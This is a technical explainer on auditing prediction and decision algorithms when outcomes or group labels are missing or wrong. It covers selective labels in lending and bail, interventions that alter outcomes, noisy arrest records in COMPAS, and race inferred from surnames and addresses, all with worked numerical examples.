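An auditor can assume that refused applicants differ from approved ones by a limited amount, which is a weaker assumption than treating the two groups as alike but stronger than assuming nothing. Suppose that within each band, the algorithm's accuracy on refused applicants is within 10 percentage points of its accuracy on approved ones. Its accuracy is then between 86 and 100 percent (the maximum possible) for the 50 refused applicants in the low-risk band, and between 62 and 82 percent for the 350 in the high-risk band. The algorithm is therefore correct for between 260 and 337 of the 400 refused applicants, and its overall accuracy is between 80.0 and 87.7 percent.

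Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, develop this idea into a general method. They place the limit on the outcomes rather than on the algorithm's accuracy, so one limit gives bounds for the Brier score, error rates and many other measures. For applicants with characteristics x, the overall default rate is

default rate among the approved + share refused · δ(x)

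where δ(x) is the difference between the default rates of refused and approved applicants with those characteristics. Nobody can observe δ(x), so the auditor sets limits on it. A simple choice is to let the refused default at between 1 and Γ times the rate of the approved. If 10 percent of approved applicants of some kind default, the lender refuses 70 percent of that kind, and Γ is 2, then the overall default rate is between 10 and 17 percent. Setting Γ to 1 brings back the reweighted answer, and removing all limits on δ(x) brings back the range without assumptions.

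Rambachan and colleagues tried the method on 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. About a third became loans, and 2 percent of those defaulted within five months. They tested a credit score that they had trained on the approved loans. Its mean squared error, the two-outcome Brier score, was 0.143 under unconfoundedness. With Γ at 2, it could range from 0.138 to 0.182. The area under the ROC curve was 0.637, and with Γ at only 1.5 it could range from 0.575 to 0.705.

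The errors look far too large for a bank with a 2 percent default rate, where a constant forecast of 2 percent would have an error of about 0.02. Either the score was badly calibrated or the test data had many more defaults. The figures are therefore more informative about the method than about the bank's lending.

The method is perhaps most useful for testing how fragile a finding is. Under unconfoundedness, the squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. The ranges for the two groups begin to overlap only when Γ reaches 1.69. To dismiss the gap, a critic must argue that applicants without a loan could be at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar applicants with one. People who know the business can debate that number more easily than "confounding" in general. The gap also depends on the choice of measure, since the areas under the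 curve for the two income groups were almost equal to begin with (0.616 and 0.603).

The application also assumes that applicants without a loan are never safer than similar applicants with one. This is doubtful, because some applicants without a loan turned down the bank's offer, possibly after a better one from a competitor.

An auditor may be able to base the limits on data instead of judgment, for example by using a *proxy outcome*, such as whether a refused applicant later defaulted on a credit card from the same bank. The auditor must then assume that the proxy matches the real outcome as often among refused applicants as among approved ones.

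### Strict and lenient decision-makers

Differences between decision-makers are another source of evidence. Suppose the lender randomly assigns each application to one of two loan officers, so that each officer gets a similar group of 500 applicants.

| | Strict officer | Lenient officer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Approved | 200 (40%) | 400 (80%) |
| Repaid | 180 | 330 |
| Defaulted | 20 | 70 |
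| Algorithm right about the approved | 188 (94%) | 352 (88%) |

The lenient officer's applicants are a random half of the total, and only 100 of them lack an outcome. The algorithm is therefore correct for between 352 and 452 of these 500 applicants, an accuracy of 70.4 to 90.4 percent. Apart from sampling error, the same range applies to all 1,000 applicants. Random assignment alone has halved the width of the original range.

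*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the term, used lenient decision-makers to compare algorithms with judges. Its method, *contraction*, works like this in the lending example:

1. Take the 400 loans that the most lenient officer approved.
2. Rank the borrowers by the risk that the algorithm predicts.
3. Remove the riskiest until the number left matches the approval rate of interest. To match the strict officer's 40 percent, keep the safest 200.
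4. Count the defaults among those left, and divide by all 500 applications.

If 12 of the safest 200 defaulted, the algorithm's *failure rate* is 12 out of 500, or 2.4 percent. The strict officer's is 20 out of 500, or 4 percent, so the algorithm would have made fewer bad loans at the same approval rate. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method to find that algorithms could outperform some judges on bail decisions.

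*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* calls contraction a heuristic, with good reason. The method gives no estimate for approval rates above the lenient officer's 80 percent. It also assumes that the algorithm would have refused the 100 applicants whom that officer refused. If the algorithm would have ranked 30 of them among the safest 200, and all 30 would have defaulted, its failure rate could be as high as 8.4 percent.

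*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows that random assignment allows an exact comparison of two human decision-makers, even when many outcomes are missing. The lenient officer made 50 more bad loans than the strict one. We don't know how many good borrowers either of them turned away, but both had about the same number of good applicants, and the lenient officer approved 150 more of them, so that officer must have turned away 150 fewer. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the lenient officer made 100 fewer mistakes in 500 decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this method to test whether people decide better with an AI's advice, by randomly choosing the cases in which they see it.

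An algorithm that has never made the decisions can't be compared so exactly. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) shows that the uncertainty comes only from applicants whom the officers refused and the algorithm would accept. When both would refuse someone, they are either both right or both wrong. In the lending example, the algorithm would accept 120 of the 400 refused applicants. If an approval counts as a prediction of repayment, the officers were right about 510 of the 600 approved applicants and the algorithm about 540. Over all 1,000 applicants, the algorithm is between 9 percentage points less accurate and 15 points more accurate than the officers, depending on how many of those 120 would have repaid. That range is 24 points wide, compared with 40 for the algorithm's accuracy on its own.

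Data from two groups of decision-makers can narrow the range further. According to D'Amour, the best approach without more assumptions is to take the known repayments from whichever group reveals more repayments, and the known defaults from whichever reveals more defaults. This can give a tighter range than using the most lenient group for both.

### Extrapolating across judges

If one officer approved everybody, the auditor could use that officer's cases and ignore the rest. No officer in the lending example did, but the auditor can extrapolate from the two officers' approval rates. The algorithm was correct for 94 percent of approved applicants at an approval rate of 40 percent, and for 88 percent at a rate of 80 percent. Extending a straight line through these points to an approval rate of 100 percent gives an estimated accuracy of 85 percent. The standard error is about 2.6 points, more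 than twice that of the simple 90 percent estimate. With only two officers, the auditor also can't tell whether the true relationship is a straight line.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, apply this reasoning to 595,186 bail cases heard by 268 judges in New York City between 2008 and 2013. For a given court and time, the assignment of judges to defendants was close to random. The outcome was pretrial *misconduct*, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. They trained an algorithm on released defendants, without using race, and set its threshold so that it recommended release at the same rate as the judges, 73 percent.

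They then asked whether the algorithm treated Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential equally. That requires outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail. Arnold and colleagues show that the auditor doesn't need to know each person's outcome, only two averages for each race:

- the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct if released
- the share who would commit misconduct *and* for whom the algorithm recommends release

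For each judge, they calculated both shares among released defendants of each race, after adjusting for court and time. They plotted the shares against the judges' release rates, fitted a curve for each race, and read off each curve's value at a release rate of 100 percent.

Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the algorithm recommended release for white defendants 7.9 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. This accounts for 76 percent of the overall 10.4-point gap in its recommendations. The working-paper version, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), reports 8 points and 77 percent.

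Most of the 7.9-point gap comes from defendants who would commit misconduct. The estimated averages imply that the algorithm recommends release for about 65 percent of white defendants in this group (0.226/0.346) and 49 percent of Black defendants (0.213/0.436). Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero, so an audit limited to them, as under some versions of equal opportunity, could have missed the disparity.

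A simple calculation using only released defendants gives a gap 1.2 points smaller, so selective labels barely affected the result in New York, where judges released nearly three quarters of defendants. This gives little reassurance about a bank that lends to a third of its applicants, because the bank observes repayment for a much smaller share of cases.

The method requires that the trend among real judges continue up to a release rate of 100 percent, and that judges affect misconduct only by releasing people. If lenient judges also ordered less supervision, for example, that might change how their defendants behave. The method doesn't require a theory of how judges decide, and the judges needn't agree on who is risky.

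The follow-up paper, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025), uses the same extrapolation to repair an algorithm. According to the 2024 draft, a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points (8 percent) higher than white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The gap came from the model's inputs. For instance, Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction than white defendants with equal misconduct potential. Arnold and colleagues estimated this difference for each input, subtracted it, and refitted the model, which eliminated the gap and reduced the mean squared error by 12.1 percent.

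Making a model fairer usually reduces its accuracy somewhat. Here the conventional model had learned only from released defendants, and correcting for that improved its predictions enough to outweigh the loss. But the adjustment uses race explicitly, which could expose a court to a legal claim of unequal treatment even though it removes an unequal effect.

### Gaps between groups

Selective labels can completely hide a gap between groups. Suppose an auditor wants to compare the share of creditworthy applicants who get a loan in each group. Among approved applicants, that share is 100 percent in both groups by definition, so the gap is zero no matter how unfairly the lender behaves. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that for this and two other common measures, a zero gap among accepted people doesn't guarantee a zero gap overall.

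A common remedy is to predict the missing outcomes and calculate the gap from the completed data. Valdrighi and colleagues work out the resulting distortion. For the gap in the share of people able to repay, it is

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and ε is the average error of the predictions for those people. Suppose the predictions overstate repayment by 10 points in both groups, and the lender refuses half of one group and a fifth of the other. The distortion is 5 − 2 = 3 points, even though the predictions are equally wrong for everyone.

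The distortion from missing outcomes becomes more serious when a lender repeatedly adjusts its decisions to reduce the measured gap, because the measured gap may shrink through a change in the distortion rather than in the true gap. Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning method that limits both the distortion and the true gap. In partly simulated settings, it achieved about the same fairness over time as a method given every outcome. The theory assumes that decisions depend only on recorded characteristics.

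Regulators may also want to know whether a lender could have used a fairer algorithm that was just as accurate. US employment law, for example, can forbid a selection procedure if an equally useful alternative would do less harm to a protected group. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study the *fairness–accuracy frontier*. They compare algorithms on fairness and on accuracy for each of two groups. An algorithm is on the frontier if no alternative does better on one of these three measures without doing worse on another.

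When some outcomes are missing, the frontier is uncertain, but Liu and colleagues provide a test that requires no assumption about why outcomes are missing. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of favourable decisions are. If the current algorithm is off the frontier for every possible set of missing outcomes, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

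An alternative prediction can be more accurate than the algorithm's whatever the missing outcomes are. Suppose a lender approved 95 percent of some kind of applicant, 80 percent of those approved repaid, and the algorithm predicts default for every applicant of this kind. Even if all the refused applicants would have defaulted, 76 percent of the whole group would repay, so predicting "repay" is certain to be more accurate. The fairness measure depends only on the decisions, so missing outcomes don't affect it.

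For other measures of accuracy and fairness, Liu and colleagues have to assume that outcomes are missing at random. Their October 2026 draft does not yet include an application to real data.

### Predictions that change the outcome

In the lending example, an auditor can at least see which outcomes are missing. When staff act on a prediction, the log may contain an outcome for everyone, but some of those outcomes happened only because of the prediction. The table gives two invented hospital models. One warns of a dangerous infection, and doctors treat the patients it flags. The other predicts which unconscious patients will not recover, and doctors withdraw life support from those it flags.

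| | Infection warning | Forecast of no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Would have had the predicted outcome if nobody had acted on the flag | 80 | 50 |
| Had the predicted outcome after doctors acted | 20 | 100 |
| Flags that look correct in the records | 20% | 100% |
| Flags that were really correct | 80% | 50% |

Acting on the infection model's predictions saved 60 people from infection, and each of them counts as a false alarm. The other model looks perfect because acting on its predictions makes them come true, so it would look equally perfect if it had flagged patients at random.

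Coston and colleagues partly solve the infection model's problem by defining *counterfactual error rates*, which compare each prediction with what would have happened without the intervention. A warning about a patient whom treatment saved then counts as correct. Auditors can estimate these rates with the doubly robust formula by treating everyone who received the intervention as a case with a missing outcome.

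Coston and colleagues tested this on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide whether to investigate each call, and an investigation can reduce the risk to the child. The outcome was whether another call about the same case came within six months. They trained one model on the outcomes of all calls and another only on calls that staff did not investigate. The first model looked better when judged against the recorded outcomes, but the two looked equal when judged only on calls without an investigation. The second model did better on the doubly robust estimate, which also showed that the first underestimated the risk in cases where investigations had helped.

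The true answer is unknown, but another check also favors the second model. If staff investigated only the half of calls that each model rated riskiest, the first model would miss nearly half of the children whom social workers later removed from home, and the second would miss 27 percent. The estimate could be wrong if hotline staff used information that wasn't recorded, and the check could be wrong if social workers misjudged which children to remove.

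Interventions can also make an unfair tool look fair. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) simulate a school that gives tutors to students at risk of failing. Before the school adopts the tool, 60 percent of the minority students who need a tutor get one, compared with 40 percent of the majority students who do. The tool has the same recorded error rates for both groups, missing 20 percent of the students who fail and flagging 10 percent of those who pass. But many of those who passed did so only because they had a tutor. If tutoring always works, these figures imply that the tool identifies just 38 percent of the minority students who need a tutor and 52 percent of the majority students who do. A school that followed it would therefore help fewer minority students than before. The tool identifies a smaller share of the students who need a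 tutor when tutoring is more effective.

Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to audit because acting on them may prevent anyone from finding out whether they were correct. The standard medical example is a coma after cardiac arrest. If doctors expect no recovery and withdraw life support, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Schoeffer and colleagues (2025) call the missing outcome *indeterminate*. They found that different reasonable ways of filling it in produced models that performed similarly on patients with known outcomes but made substantially different predictions for other patients.

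Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, study 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients, of whom 1,429 had no usable outcome because doctors had limited treatment or another crisis, such as organ failure, had intervened. Without assumptions about the missing outcomes, any model's accuracy on the 2,497 patients could only be narrowed to a range 57 percentage points wide. Some earlier studies counted all such patients as failures to recover, which mostly trains a model to predict when doctors will limit treatment.

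Shen and colleagues instead used three to five experts' estimates of each patient's chance of recovery had treatment continued. They scored models separately on known outcomes and on agreement with the experts. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well could differ greatly on the unknown ones, and closer agreement with the experts generally reduced accuracy on the known cases. The experts' estimates are opinions and may reflect the same pessimism that led to the withdrawal of treatment. Reporting the two results separately at least shows how much of the evaluation depends on those opinions.

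The cleanest evidence comes from predictions that nobody acts on, as in Dutta and colleagues' test of the sepsis model. Once a model is in use, an organisation can withhold its predictions from staff in a random share of cases, though this may be unacceptable for a life-saving alert. Similarly, a lender could approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would bear the cost of any defaults. If it had approved a random 40 of the 400 refused applicants in the example, and the algorithm had been right about 28 of them, the estimated accuracy for all 1,000 applicants would be 82 percent, with a standard error of about 3 points. This estimate would require no assumption about why officers refuse people.

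An experiment can also measure whether the predictions help anyone, which accuracy does not show. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations should treat a prediction as part of an intervention. They cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. A dropout warning system in Wisconsin schools seems to have had little or no effect.

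Selective labels and predictions that change behaviour can occur together. A lender's algorithm decides who gets a loan, applicants adapt to it, and the lender retrains it on the results. Research on *performative prediction* shows that if people react only mildly to each new model, repeated retraining settles on a stable one. That result assumes the lender sees every outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining on accepted applicants alone can take the lender as far from that stable model as the range of possible models allows.

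In their example, the problem arises even if applicants don't react to the model. Every applicant would repay, but only 10 percent have a certain feature. The model is simple, so raising its estimate of repayment for people with the feature lowers its estimate for everyone else by the same amount. The lender accepts only people with the feature, and they all repay. Each retraining therefore raises the estimate for them and lowers it for the other 90 percent, whom the model wrongly predicts will default. The lender's records still show perfect accuracy because they include outcomes only for the accepted applicants.

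A more flexible model may avoid this failure, but the risk remains with any model because the lender never collects the outcomes that would reveal the mistake. Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case for refused applicants, within limits on how likely they are to repay. The retrained model stays within a calculable distance of the one that full information would produce. That distance shrinks as the lender accepts more applicants or can justify narrower limits. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome.

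## When the recorded outcome or group is wrong

Even when every case has a recorded outcome and group, some records may be wrong. Staff may enter the wrong outcome, for example by crediting a repayment to another borrower's account. Better data entry would fix such mistakes, but it would not help where the records are accurate and measure the wrong thing, such as arrests when the auditor wants to know who offended.

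### Random recording errors

Suppose an algorithm is right about a share a of cases, and a share r of the recorded outcomes are wrong. With only two possible outcomes, a prediction agrees with the record if both are right or both are wrong. If recording errors are equally common whether or not the algorithm was right, then

apparent accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
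| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong records | 5% | 15% |
| Prediction and record both right | 85.5% | 76.5% |
| Prediction and record both wrong | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Apparent accuracy | 86% | 78% |

The algorithm is equally accurate for both groups, and the 8-point gap comes entirely from errors in the records. A larger log would only make the gap look more certain.

Recording errors can also hide a real gap in accuracy between groups. If an algorithm is 95 percent accurate for a group with 15 percent wrong records and 85 percent accurate for a group with 5 percent wrong records, it appears to be 81.5 percent accurate for both.

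An auditor who knows r for each group can reverse the formula:

a = (apparent accuracy − r) / (1 − 2r)

For group B, this gives (0.78 − 0.15)/0.70, or 90 percent. But if the auditor believed that only 10 percent of group B's records were wrong, the answer would be 85 percent.

The correction also fails if recording errors are related to the predictions. A prediction may influence the recorded outcome and make the algorithm look too accurate, as with the sepsis alerts that doctors could see. If we assume nothing about this relationship, the true accuracy can be anywhere within r of the apparent accuracy, because each wrong record changes whether only one prediction counts as correct. For group B, that range is 63 to 93 percent.

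ProPublica's COMPAS data has matching errors in 3.75 percent of cases. If these all produced wrong outcomes at random, the true share of correct predictions would be about 67 percent instead of the recorded 66, so the errors hardly matter for overall accuracy.

Error rates can be much more sensitive. Suppose a disease algorithm misses 20 percent of ill patients and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy ones in each of two groups of 10,000 patients. In both groups, 5 percent of the recorded outcomes are wrong, at random.

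| | Group with 10% ill | Group with 40% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as ill | 1,400 | 4,100 |
| Of these, actually healthy | 450 | 300 |
| Recorded as ill but predicted healthy | 595 | 1,030 |
| Apparent false negative rate | 42.5% | 25.1% |
| True false negative rate | 20% | 20% |

The algorithm and the records are equally good in both groups, yet the audit shows a 17-point gap. In the group where the disease is rare, a third of the people recorded as ill are actually healthy. The algorithm correctly predicts that most of them are healthy, but the audit counts those predictions as missed cases.

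Software can sometimes suggest where records are worst. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) estimates label errors without verified labels, for models that outline objects in images. When the researchers eroded one group's outlines in a dataset of faces, that group's estimated error rate rose from 3 to 15 percent, while the other group's stayed near 3 percent. In another dataset, the estimates were 14 and 27 percent before any erosion. The paper treats these figures as signs of possible bias rather than measurements of the true error, so a high estimate is mainly a reason to check that group's records by hand.

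### Outcomes that measure something else

US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients, judging by signs of uncontrolled illness. Because of unequal access to care, less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs.

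According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

An audit that used cost as the outcome could have missed this completely. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but a health system spends $10,000 on one and $7,000 on the other. An algorithm that predicts both amounts exactly would show no errors in the audit, but it would rank the second patient as less in need. The formula for random errors can't correct this because the algorithm's predictions contain the same distortion as the recorded outcome.

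Biased labels may do more harm when an algorithm's inputs strongly predict people's group. In experiments for *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), training on biased labels damaged equal opportunity more in datasets with such inputs. In the COMPAS data, where the inputs predicted the group weakly, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference.

### How much hidden offending would change the COMPAS findings

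Nobody has a full list of offences to compare with arrests, whereas a hospital can examine its patients. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, therefore calculate how much hidden offending it would take to change an audit's conclusions. They define α as the share of white defendants who reoffended without a new arrest. For simplicity, they assume that every arrest reflects a real offence and that the records for Black defendants are complete. Alternatively, α can stand for how much more hidden offending there is among white defendants than among Black defendants.

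With reoffending as the positive outcome, the true false negative rate for white defendants must lie between these limits:

lower limit = m / (m + c + α)

upper limit = (m + α) / (m + c + α)

Here m is the share of white defendants with a new arrest whom COMPAS rated lower risk, and c is the share with a new arrest whom it rated higher risk. The lower limit applies if all the hidden offenders had higher-risk scores, and the upper limit if they all had lower-risk scores. Similar formulas cover the other measures.

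Setting α at 12 percent makes the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Applying the formulas to ProPublica's original counts gives these ranges:

| | Black defendants, recorded | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, with 12% hidden offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 5 to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37 to 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% | 59 to 94% |

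The rates of reoffending are equal here, yet both gaps in error rates remain however the hidden offenders are distributed. So these gaps can't be due only to different rates of reoffending, as some people have argued.

Fogliato and colleagues also show that the true gaps can't both be smaller than the recorded ones, whatever the value of α. The gap in false positive rates is smaller only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23 percent of the hidden offenders as higher risk, while the gap in false negative rates is smaller only if it rated more than 52 percent of them as higher risk.

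The evidence that COMPAS scores mean the same for both groups is more fragile. COMPAS appears equally calibrated for Black and white defendants in a standard regression test. With 4 percent hidden offenders it could fail that test, and with 7 percent it would fail however they were spread across the scores. In a second test, which compares rearrest rates score by score, 20 hidden offenders, fewer than 1 percent of the white defendants, are enough to make it fail if all of them scored 8.

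The figure of 20 is a worst case, and "fail" means only that the difference becomes statistically significant. Twenty more reoffenders at one score would make little practical difference to most defendants. When Fogliato and colleagues limited how many offenders could be hidden at any one score, the number needed to make it fail rose only to 30.

Label errors can also make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing data, and it seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders. If 6.9 percent of the white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated. In that case, a developer who adjusted it using arrest data might have made it worse.

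Auditors can use outside evidence to judge how large α might be. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. Unequal policing seems to matter less for violent crime, though the evidence is limited. An auditor could therefore repeat the analysis with only violent offences as the outcome and see whether the conclusions change.

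*The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces these limits by computer and extends the approach to other kinds of data bias. It warns that such analysis can be dangerously reassuring if its assumptions are unrealistic.

### Testing whether an algorithm predicts the wrong thing

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) instead offers a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts the intended outcome better than something it shouldn't predict, such as race. The auditor recalibrates the algorithm's scores separately for each outcome, computes a Brier or logarithmic penalty for every case, and tests whether the penalties are lower for the intended outcome. Passing the test is evidence that the algorithm predicts the intended outcome better, but failing it is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

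COMPAS narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a required 0.025. It clearly failed the test for whether a person was under 25. A model that Coston trained to predict first-year law school grades also failed for race.

Even with recalibration, the test has a weakness because rare or very common outcomes are easy to predict. In the law school data, 93 percent of students were white and half had above-median grades. A forecast that gave every student the same probability would have an average logarithmic penalty of 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so almost any model would fail the test. The same problem affects the COMPAS result for age, since under-25s are a minority of defendants.

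The area under the ROC curve avoids this problem. For the law school model, it was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for grades, which is a cause for concern. For COMPAS, it was 0.70 for rearrest, 0.69 for being under 25 and 0.68 for race. Even if COMPAS had clearly passed this test, that would not have shown that arrests are a good measure of offending.

### Inferring people's race from names and addresses

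Auditors may have to guess people's groups as well. US lenders generally can't collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so regulators have inferred it with a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* (BISG). Estimates based on BISG supported a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans. The method combines two kinds of census data:

P(race given surname and place) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(place given race)

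Suppose 40 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 60 percent are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 0.5 in every 10,000 white Americans. For someone with that surname who lives there, multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for Black and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for white. The probability that the person is Black is therefore 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 percent. The calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other.

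An auditor can use these probabilities in two ways. For a *thresholded* estimate, the auditor assigns a person to a group if the probability is high enough, and usually leaves out everyone else. For a *weighted* estimate, the auditor counts the person above in both groups, with a weight of 0.73 among Black applicants and 0.27 among white applicants.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness* why the two methods err differently. Their examples have a richer neighbourhood, with 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poorer one, with 30 from A and 70 from B. The auditor knows only where people live. The first two rows below use the paper's approval rates, and the third reverses which group has the advantage within neighbourhoods.

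| Approval rates within each neighbourhood | True gap | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone approved in the richer one, nobody in the poorer one | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B 10 points higher (80% and 70%; 30% and 20%) | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |
| Group A 10 points higher (80% and 70%; 30% and 20%) | 30 points | 54 points | 22 points |

Thresholding treats everyone in the richer neighbourhood as group A and everyone in the poorer one as group B, so it measures the gap between neighbourhoods. Weighting assigns both groups in a neighbourhood the same approval rate, so it misses any difference between them there. It underestimates the gap if group A is approved more often than group B within the same neighbourhood, and overestimates it if the reverse is true. The statistical bias in the weighted estimate of a group's approval rate is the negative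 of the average covariance between membership and approval among people with the same inferred probability, divided by the group's share of the population.

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications for which they knew applicants' race. When they inferred race from location alone, the thresholded estimates overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the weighted estimates understated them. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5 to 63 percent and increased the overstatement. A low threshold isn't reliably better, though, because its smaller error came from two opposing biases that happened to offset each other.

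Thresholding does not always overstate gaps, either. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) matched 1.85 million North Carolina voters, who had stated their own race, with average car insurance premiums for their age, gender and ZIP code. They then used each voter's first name, surname and address to assign them to the most probable group. Of the voters labelled Black, 74 percent were Black, but the method identified only 65 percent of all Black voters.

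| Monthly premium compared with white voters | Stated race | Inferred race | Inferred race, if errors only mixed the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | +2.66 | +3.42 | +1.71 |
| Hispanic voters | +3.55 | +3.32 | +2.52 |
| Asian voters | +2.04 | +1.77 | +1.68 |

Mislabelling mixes white people into the other groups, which on its own shrinks every gap. But a Black voter in a mostly white area is more likely to be labelled white, so the people labelled Black come disproportionately from mostly Black areas, where premiums also differ for other reasons. For Black voters, this more than offset the shrinkage. The premiums were averages that varied only by age, gender and ZIP code, so location probably matters more here than it would with real customers' prices.

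### Error rates with uncertain groups

Approval rates require only decisions and groups. False negative rates also depend on outcomes, and Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, derive the statistical bias for these and similar measures. The weighted false negative rate for a group adds up the membership probabilities of all the missed positives and divides by the sum for all actual positives. Its bias is

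[(1 − W) · M · ε − W · (1 − M) · ε′] / s

W is the group's weighted false negative rate, M is the false negative rate for everyone, and s is the group's true share of actual positives. The unknowns ε and ε′ are the average amounts by which the probabilities overstate membership of the group, with ε covering the positives that the algorithm missed and ε′ covering those it caught.

Suppose W is 32 percent, M is 30 percent and s is 20 percent. If the probabilities overstate membership by 3 points among both missed and caught positives, the bias is only −0.3 points. If they understate it by 3 points among missed positives and overstate it by 3 points among caught ones, the bias is −6.4 points, and the group's true false negative rate is 38 percent. The bias therefore depends mostly on whether the errors differ between missed and caught positives.

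An auditor who doesn't know ε and ε′ can try a range of plausible values and report the highest and lowest results. Wastvedt and colleagues also give a simpler limit for cases where ε and ε′ have the same sign. The bias is then at most

(1 + W) · |1 − inferred share of positives / true share of positives|

If the group's share of actual positives is 21 percent when estimated from the probabilities and its true share is 20 percent, the limit is 6.6 points. The true share has to come from another source, such as published disease rates. The limit works reasonably well for false negative and false positive rates but is too loose to be useful for predictive values.

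In simulations with samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people, chance error was usually larger than this bias. The main exception was when group membership strongly affected the outcome in ways that the inferred probabilities didn't capture. BISG is also much less reliable for some groups. Its area under the ROC curve is 0.93 to 0.95 for the four largest US racial and ethnic groups, but only 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives.

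Wastvedt and colleagues applied the method to an algorithm for osteoporosis, using 100,000 records of women on Medicare. Some differences in false positive rates between groups persisted even with large errors in the probabilities, as long as those errors were unrelated to the algorithm's mistakes. In the worst case, with errors of 20 percent that were perfectly related to the mistakes, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. Wastvedt and colleagues think the errors are probably unrelated, since an unusual surname shouldn't affect bone health. That seems less certain for addresses, which can affect access to doctors and therefore who gets diagnosed.

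### What two separate datasets can settle

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two datasets. One has decisions, outcomes, surnames and addresses, and the other, such as a census, has surnames, addresses and race. If the auditor can't link individuals across the two, they generally can't determine the gap between racial groups, however many records there are.

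The third lending pattern above shows why. The lender approved 77 of the 100 people in the richer neighbourhood. Only 30 people there belong to group B, so group A received between 47 and 70 of those approvals. In the poorer neighbourhood, group A received between 0 and 23 of the 23 approvals. Group A therefore received between 47 and 93 of the 100 approvals in total, and the gap is between 6 points in favour of group B and 86 points in favour of group A. The true gap is 30 points, but the data don't show which group did better.

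The range shrinks to a single value if surname and address perfectly predict race, or if they perfectly predict both the lender's decisions and the outcomes. In the first pattern, everyone in a neighbourhood got the same decision, so the gap in approvals must be 40 points. The range also shrinks to a single value if we assume that race is unrelated to decisions and outcomes among people with the same surname and address, but an audit for discrimination can hardly assume this. In real data, Kallus and colleagues found wide ranges for mortgages when they inferred race from location and income, and narrow ranges for drug doses when they used genetic data.

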